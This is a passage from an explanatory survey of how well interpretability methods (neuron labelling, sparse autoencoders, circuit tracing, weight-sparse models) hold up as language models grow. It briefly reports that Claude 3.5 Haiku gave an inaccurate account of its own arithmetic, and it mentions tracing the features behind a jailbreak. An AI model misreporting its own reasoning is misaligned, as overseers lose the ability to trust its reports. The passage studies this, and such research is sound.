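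The same summary reports a much lower estimate from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Cammarata estimates how many poles have one main function, while Hilton estimates how much of the computation anyone can explain. Researchers could know the main function of every pole and still be unable to explain how the model combines them to produce an answer.

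Potts's objection seems too strong if the descriptions are accurate, since it should be easier to trace a computation through units that people can describe. Nanda's worry that readable neurons could still do something dangerous in combination is harder to answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and says that some people have taken his claims too far. He also now thinks of a neuron more as a gate that lets some information through and blocks other information than as a noun such as "car". On that view, a label for what activates a neuron is an incomplete explanation because it omits how the neuron affects the computation.

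Neurons are also only one part of a language model. They sit in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate with attention layers that move information between tokens. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect one tool to be enough. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he thinks the MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to use different methods for attention and for the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

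Both the essay and the companion paper come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer. IBTimes UK puts its valuation at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and The Cognitive Revolution's title mentions a machine-learning research agent that costs $1,000 a month. This is no reason to dismiss the findings, especially as Cammarata is arguing against his own earlier work, but it makes it important that outsiders can reproduce them. The sparsity measurements in inneratom-ai's post are a first step, and the author plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

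Cammarata has another reason for optimism about large models besides the share of neurons with one job. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer constrains the ones that cross it, and argues that understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. He thinks a concept such as deception probably consists of many smaller pieces that nobody can list in advance. If the comparison is right, labels for new neurons should become more accurate and take less work as the labelled share of a model grows, and the effect should be at least as strong in large models as in small ones. Researchers could measure this by hiding some of the labels from an agent and recording how well it describes the remaining neurons. Cammarata calls the idea that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

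## Learned features in larger models

When a model's neurons are hard to read, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for more readable units, called features, in its activations. Between 2023 and 2026, they scaled this method from a one-layer toy model to models with a trillion parameters. Judging whether it keeps working as models grow requires checking whether people can describe the features, how many features the model needs, and how much of its activity the features leave out.

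### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where x is the model's activation vector and wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's direction, with length 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

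The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose the vector (3, 4) occurs often. An SAE could rebuild it from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ. The single direction (0.6, 0.8), with strength 5, would rebuild it equally well with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours directions that match recurring patterns. The formula does not measure whether people can understand a feature, so researchers have to check that separately.

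The penalty also makes feature strengths too low. In this example, with λ = 1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.5 instead of the correct 5. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) and kept only the k strongest features on each token, with k fixed in advance.

Improving one of the three quantities can make another worse. A higher k lowers reconstruction error, but Gao and colleagues found that it also made features harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens. A dictionary with one entry per datapoint would have no reconstruction error, so one can infer little about readability from a low error without also knowing the dictionary's size and the number of active features.

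### From one layer to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one 4,096-feature dictionary in detail. They concluded that the typical feature was interpretable and found features that matched no single neuron.

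In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether this would work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another responded to errors in several programming languages but not to typos in English prose. When the researchers artificially activated this feature strongly on correct code, the model invented an error message.

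"Scaling Monosemanticity" also used Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model than the one being studied, to explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. For 82% of the features checked in the smallest SAE, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, so the SAE was not simply rediscovering neurons.

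These tests show that when a feature is strongly active, the concept in its label is usually present. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. A label can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" gets a high automated score. They expect such errors to get worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific.

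Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, where most features seemed interpretable to them, even on randomly chosen activations. GPT-4's features were often more complex, and some represented technical concepts like algebraic rings. Many of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, didn't fit a single meaning well enough. This suggests that the stronger model's features were harder to describe, though the judgement was informal. They also lacked the resources to train the GPT-4 SAE until it stopped improving, and they thought that better methods and larger SAEs might solve the problem.

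### How many features a larger model needs

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training text. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

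The number of live features grew more slowly than the dictionary. About 2% of the features in Anthropic's smallest SAE were dead, compared with 65% in its largest, so a dictionary 32 times the size had about 11 times as many live features. This was partly an engineering problem, since Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their SAE with 16 million features. But even the 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest SAE would take a person a million hours to read at five minutes each.

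Some of the extra features are more specific versions of old ones. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. As with narrower neurons, there are more of these specific features to find. But a model doesn't need a separate feature for everything it knows. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

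These comparisons vary the size of the SAE but not the model. Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the model, using a series that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. For example, if the error fell as n^−0.2 in a small model and n^−0.1 in a large one, where n is the number of features, halving it would take 32 times as many features in the small model and 1,024 times as many in the large one.

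This is some of the best evidence that scale itself makes models harder to read, because the models differed in little besides size. But it concerns how much people have to read, not whether they can understand each feature. The fixed limit of 32 may also have put larger models at a disadvantage. If they use more features at once, a higher limit would narrow the gap but give people more to read on every token.

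For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error, measured as a share of the error from always guessing the average activation:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million features and 0.30 for 16 million. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many features, and the total stays above 0.20 however large the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues suggest that this floor may come from parts of the activations that SAEs can't capture, such as unstructured noise, which may contain nothing for people to read.

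### What the missing part costs

Researchers can measure how much it matters what an SAE's reconstruction misses by replacing a model's activations with that reconstruction and checking how much worse the model's predictions become. When Gao and colleagues did this at one layer of GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on a more common measure. This measure compares the rise in loss when the SAE's output replaces the activations with the rise when all the activations are set to zero. Zeroing the activations ruins the model, so an SAE can score high and still raise the loss substantially. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 12, for example, an SAE that recovered 98.2% would still raise it by 0.18, which can be the difference between two generations of models.

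The reconstruction lost as much performance as GPT-4 gained from the last 90% of its training compute. Some of the abilities that separate GPT-4 from a weaker model could therefore depend on activity outside the dictionary. The 10% figure doesn't mean that 90% of GPT-4's abilities were missing, however, since abilities don't grow in proportion to compute.

By this measure, the problem should get worse as models improve, unless SAEs improve too. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−0.1, where C is compute, and an SAE always adds 0.1 to the loss. A weak model with 0.5 of removable loss would then perform like a model trained with about 1/6 of its compute, while a strong model with 0.25 would perform like one trained with about 1/29. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

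### The structured remainder

If an SAE's error came only from features that its dictionary was too small to include, a larger dictionary would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). For each SAE, they fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation vector.

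If an SAE misses a feature, a linear map from the model's activations should be able to predict the resulting error, because the feature's strength is roughly a weighted sum of those activations. Engels and colleagues found that such a map typically explained about half of the variation in the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. A separate linear probe predicted the size of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation. Larger SAEs also did worst on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

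The rest of the error, the nonlinear part that no linear map could predict, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. In some other layers it seemed to shrink a little. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. The nonlinear part also contributed to the rise in the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

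Better encoding barely reduced the nonlinear part. SAEs from earlier parts of the network could predict 4% to 14% of it, so some of it may become readable once researchers study several layers together.

Engels and colleagues found this remainder in all the models they studied, but they didn't measure whether its share grows with model size. Their results show that larger dictionaries alone may not remove it, so developers of a stronger model couldn't count on a larger SAE of the same kind for full coverage.

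### Features that fill up the dictionary

Some features may need more than one dimension. For example, a model could represent the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 11 p.m. is close to 1 a.m. Each SAE feature is a single direction, so an SAE might use many features to cover the circle, each active for a short stretch of the day. A person could label every one, but they would take up space that the SAE could have used for rarer features.

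Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. A feature manifold is a curve or surface, such as this circle, on which a feature's possible values lie. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss from a feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of dictionary entries the SAE uses for that feature. The SAE does best by putting each new entry where it reduces the total loss most.

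If β is larger than α, extra entries for a common feature soon stop helping, and the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its dictionary size, N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times larger would find only about 25 times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million entries found 3 million features, even though only the most common feature was a manifold.

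Michaud and colleagues don't know the values of α and β in real models, so they leave open whether this happens in practice. Their experiments give some reason to doubt it. SAEs spread thousands of entries over some artificial manifolds where every point was the same distance from the centre. But when that distance varied, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, adding entries stopped helping at about two per dimension. They consider this case more realistic. They also found few of the nearly identical directions in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 that one would expect if many entries covered the same manifold.

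If the problem occurs, it gets worse as dictionaries grow. It would then be worse in larger models, because they need larger dictionaries, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test models of different sizes.

### The random-network baseline

A high interpretability score should reflect something a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies with random weights, which can't have learned anything about language.

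They then had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE. A language model judge read each explanation alongside passages with some tokens marked, and decided whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Standard reconstruction measures were often similar too.

A random network can score well because it still processes the same word in a consistent way. For example, an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "river", which is easy to explain. In a control, Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by making each token's input vector new random noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

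The features did differ. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they were still active on only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores can't establish that SAEs find what trained models have learned, not that SAEs fail to find it. Changing a feature and seeing the model's behaviour change, as Templeton and colleagues did with code errors, is better evidence.

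This problem grew with model size, at least up to 6.9 billion parameters. Random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Scores also rose with size for both trained and random models. Researchers who saw only the trained models might conclude that larger models are more readable, even though some or all of the increase could be unrelated to what the models learned. To support a claim about capability, trained models' scores would have to rise faster with size than random models' scores.

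### SAEs on trillion-parameter models

By 2026, researchers could download SAEs for many open models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, released SAEs for versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They measured the reconstruction error and how well the models worked when reconstructed activations replaced the originals, and found that the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy varied between layers and components. They also used selected features to make the models refuse requests.

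*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. For the dense models, each SAE has 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The smallest dense model, with 1.7 billion parameters, has 28 layers with about 32,000 features each, or 0.9 million in total. The largest, with 27 billion, has 64 layers with about 80,000 each, or 5.2 million. Many features probably recur from one layer to the next, so the number of distinct ones should be lower. But if the number of features a model needs grows faster than its width, a fixed ratio leaves more unexplained in larger models.

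Goodfire has trained an SAE on a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer, about 33 terabytes of data after compression. Goodfire's engineers could do this in about six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, while a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week. The company shows examples of the resulting features and reports that its engineers could change the model's written reasoning by turning features up or down as the model worked.

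This is good evidence that a model's size no longer prevents researchers from training an SAE on it. It is much weaker evidence of the SAE's quality, because Goodfire gives no reconstruction error, estimate of lost compute or interpretability scores for it. The amount of data also limits what the SAE could have learned. Bricken and colleagues used more than twice as many activations for a one-layer model, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared only about three times in the data from Kimi K2.

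## Tracing whole computations in larger models

Labeling single neurons or features doesn't explain how a model combines them to reach an answer, so researchers also trace circuits. They can compare models of different sizes by counting the parts in a circuit and checking whether anyone can explain what those parts do.

### How researchers find a circuit

The parts of a traced computation are often whole MLPs and attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It determines which tokens to copy from by comparing a vector for the current token, the query, with a vector for each earlier token, the key. Each earlier token also has a value, a vector that holds the information the head copies.

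A standard test is indirect object identification. A model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". Researchers measure the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". In activation patching, they record the model's activations on a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, then rerun the original sentence with one component's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the logit difference falls sharply, that component helps to choose the name. A cruder method, ablation, sets a component's output to zero or to its average.

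Researchers keep the components that matter and test them as a group. Arora and colleagues, who trace circuits made of neurons, use two measures. Faithfulness is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the logit difference with only the named part left working. Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model left working. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model gives 1.2 without it, completeness is 0.3, so parts outside the circuit can do some of the work. Some heads act as backups for others, and patching one component at a time can miss them.

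These measurements locate a computation, but to explain it, researchers have to guess what each part does and test the guess on new inputs.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried these methods on Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the study that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite. They studied how the model finds the letter that matches the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it determines which answer is right. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26% on such questions, about what guessing gives with four options, while the full model scored 68%.

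The methods worked at this size. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total direct boost to the correct letter, and patching those 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. Some of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its score.

The researchers found it harder to explain how these heads recognise the right letter. They guessed that the heads use a feature meaning "Nth item in a list", which should work whatever the labels are. They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, then varied the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options made little difference. When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed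 to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla did badly on those prompts anyway. So the guess was partly right, but the heads also depend on something specific to the usual letters.

In this case, size didn't make the right parts harder to find. It isn't clear whether it made them harder to explain, because the smaller models couldn't do the task and so couldn't be compared. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appears only in large models because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, rather than because the task is hard.

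### The same algorithm with more parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

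The researchers studied the algorithm most closely in indirect object identification. Some attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. Models with 160 million parameters or more followed much the same steps, although the smallest lacked one type of head for detecting repeats.

The circuits had more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 for the pronoun task, 0.72 for the indirect-object and verb tasks, and 0.9 for the year task. All but the weakest model eventually performed about equally well, so the larger circuits did not come with better performance. The algorithm was about as easy to read in the large models as in the small ones, but checking every component takes more work in the large ones.

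Individual parts can also change function while the algorithm stays the same. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped after about 30 billion, as other heads took over. A head's label may therefore go out of date if developers keep training the model. This was less of a problem in larger models, whose circuits tended to keep more of the same parts.

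### Shared attention and a single bottleneck

The design of the attention layers may matter more than size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. The 7-billion-parameter version has 28 query heads per layer but only four key-value heads.

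Venkatesh tested indirect object identification, factual recall (such as completing "The capital of France is") and induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. For factual recall, he used facts that all the models in a family knew. The table shows how many heads he had to ablate to cause 80% of the possible damage.

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Factual recall |
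|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | Can't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model size had no consistent effect within either family. In Pythia, the trend for factual recall depended on the choice of facts. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the number of attention heads fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grew.

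Factual recall depended much more on the first layer's attention heads in the two larger Qwen2.5 models than in the smallest. Ablating all these heads reduced accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, 97% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. Venkatesh describes this abrupt change as a phase transition, above which the circuit collapses to a single bottleneck. He concludes that large models may be easier to study than researchers assume, since most frontier models use grouped-query attention or something similar.

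But a layer can be a bottleneck just because later layers need its output, even if the computation specific to the task happens elsewhere. The first attention layer receives little more than the raw tokens, so it is unlikely to look up the capital of France by itself. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for indirect objects was also in the first layer, which suggests that this layer does something many tasks need. Venkatesh showed that ablating other heads and layers did little harm, but he didn't test whether ablating the first layer also ruins unrelated tasks.

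The counts may not be comparable either. If each ablation in the largest Qwen2.5 model disables a shared key-value head, six of them disrupt up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 that Venkatesh ablated in the largest Pythia model for induction. This difference in counting can't explain the 93-to-1 gap in factual recall, but the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and Venkatesh formatted their factual questions differently. He acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without sharing. If he is right about attention, developers could make circuits easier to locate through their choice of architecture, as others try to do by training models whose weights are mostly zero.

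### Circuits made of neurons

An attention head or an MLP is a large unit, and an MLP can contain thousands of neurons that do different things. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000. For subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete.

This number is small largely because of better methods. Earlier researchers had mostly examined the output of each MLP, after a weight matrix has mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before that step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect reduced them further. The model was the same throughout, so comparing circuit sizes in two models means little unless the researchers used the same methods on both.

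They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

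These experiments are good evidence that the 23 neurons do roughly what their descriptions suggest. But those neurons make up only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces the outputs of the model's MLPs using 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which the nodes are the active features and the edges show how strongly each feature affects others. They then removed the weakest nodes and edges and grouped related features by hand.

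For the Dallas question, the graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

The researchers got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the method would work on the model's behaviour in general. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't show why an attention head attended to one token rather than another. The researchers say their most consistent finding is the "massive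 complexity" behind even simple answers.

A graph can be easy to read and still misdescribe the model, because it describes the transcoder's version of the computation. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had found neurons that favour years later than the one in the prompt. The transcoder's features were relevant to the task, but some worked differently from those neurons. The most influential feature for one of the predicted years favoured numbers above about 60 whatever year the prompt contained, so it could promote 62 as a year later than 90. It therefore matters that Lindsey and colleagues also changed features in the original model and checked its answers.

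### Whether more abstract features help

Lindsey and colleagues also compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller, less capable model. They ran paragraphs and their translations through each model and divided the number of features active in both languages by the number active in either. The larger model shared a higher proportion of features between languages, and the difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

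Shared features should save work, because a reader can label a feature for "opposite" once instead of once per language. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled as multilingual were active in every language. But only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so a person still had to trace each prompt separately.

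Abstract features can also be harder to recognise. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9. It is also active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model must work out when an observation ended, and in citations of a journal founded in 1960, where the year of publication depends on the volume number. Someone who saw only the citations would struggle to guess that the feature helps with addition.

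Lindsey and colleagues' comparison is evidence that concepts become more general as models grow more capable. It isn't evidence that computations become easier to follow, because they didn't report whether tracing succeeded more often in the larger model. Researchers could test this by tracing the same prompts in both models with equally accurate transcoders and comparing how much of each answer they could explain per hour of work.

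### Tasks with known answers

Most of these tasks are short, and researchers chose many of them because people already knew how a model might solve them. Tigges and colleagues picked theirs partly because even small models could do them. Such tasks make results easier to check, but they mostly test abilities that large models share with small ones. The results suggest that these shared abilities stay readable as models grow, though they are much weaker evidence about the new abilities that make a larger model more capable. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

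Patching also works best when a researcher knows which change to the input should flip the answer. Swapping two names works well, but it is much less clear what to swap to isolate how a model judges whether a legal argument is sound.

Tracing can still reveal algorithms that nobody expected. Lindsey and colleagues thought that Claude 3.5 Haiku would improvise its rhymes, but found that it often activates features for possible rhyming words before it starts the line. In 25 poems, they activated features for a different word at that point, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They also found that the model adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum's rough size and, in parallel, working out its last digit, although when asked, it claimed to have carried the one. These examples come from the minority of prompts on which tracing worked.

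Longer answers would take far more work to trace. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, they can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours. Each graph explains the choice of one token, so at that rate a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, though recurring mechanisms could reduce that time.

Language models can take over some of this work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of a graph's features and had it sort them into groups. On two-step questions about capitals, it produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also had it annotate 1,000 graphs of ordinary Wikipedia text and flag the interesting ones for people to review, but only the capitals task had a known intermediate step to check against. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in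 *ADAG*, applied another automated system to a case without a known intermediate step. It found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing these features altered the model's behaviour, a check that doesn't require knowing the algorithm in advance.

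## Models trained to be readable, and what it costs them

Most models that researchers have tried to read were trained only to perform well. Developers can also train a model to be readable and compare it with an ordinary one. If the compression argument is right and capability depends on codes that people can't read, readable models should fall further behind in performance as both kinds grow. If the gap stays constant or shrinks, large models are hard to read more because of how developers train them than because of what they can do.

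### Softmax linear units

An early attempt changed only how neurons compute their activations. In an ordinary MLP, each neuron's activation depends only on its own input. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made the neurons in a layer compete by multiplying each input by its softmax, a share between 0 and 1 that is largest for the largest input. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) become activations of about (4, 0, 0, 0), but inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) become (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature spread evenly over four neurons therefore loses three quarters of its strength, while a feature with its own neuron keeps almost all of it.

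On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. This would be expected if capable models rely on superposition. The researchers then added a normalisation step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, and the models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

To measure readability, three of the researchers judged 60 random neurons from each model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each, looking for one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. Among models with 1 to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of neurons in those trained to be readable, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. At 64 layers, the largest size, the figures were 42% and 33%. With only 60 neurons per model, that nine-point difference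 could easily be chance. The share in ordinary models was about the same at every size, so scale alone didn't seem to make neurons harder to interpret on a quick inspection.

The normalisation step also seems to have made hidden features usable again. The softmax shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but rescaling can enlarge it again for later layers to use. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that far more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words after normalisation than before. The evaluators had looked only at strong activations, so they would have missed these features. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strong activations, especially in models designed to make those activations readable.

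### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to follow.

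They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. That loss corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well.

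The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

The researchers could also predict mistakes from a circuit. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, one model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average, and the model wrongly predicted a single bracket at the end of long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The correct prediction is strong evidence that the researchers understood the algorithm, but they chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple, and each took about a day to study.

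Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions, possibly because a wider network can store more information in the pattern of its connections. If a million connections are spread over 100 million possible positions, specifying where they are takes about 8 bits per connection. With a billion positions, it takes about 11 bits, but a reader still has only a million connections to follow.

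In these small models, the trade-off between capability and readability improved with size. But every model did the same 20 tasks, so the result provides little evidence about abilities that only large models have. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar capability, so a developer who switched to this method without using more compute would get a much less capable model. Better training methods could reduce the compute needed, since many neurons in the current models never activate, but the researchers don't expect weight-sparse models to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

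A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, unlike those in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, this rule alone makes 99.9% of the weights interpretable, so the interpretable share of the nonzero weights is more informative.

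### Steerling's concept layer

The company Guide Labs tested a much cheaper constraint on much larger models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, left most of the network alone and added a concept layer just before the output. This layer writes the model's final activation vector as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for about 101,000 unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. The model's score for each possible token is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and from the remainder. For example, a score of 10 for "Paris" might consist of 4 from a concept for French geography, 3 from unlabelled concepts and 3 from the remainder.

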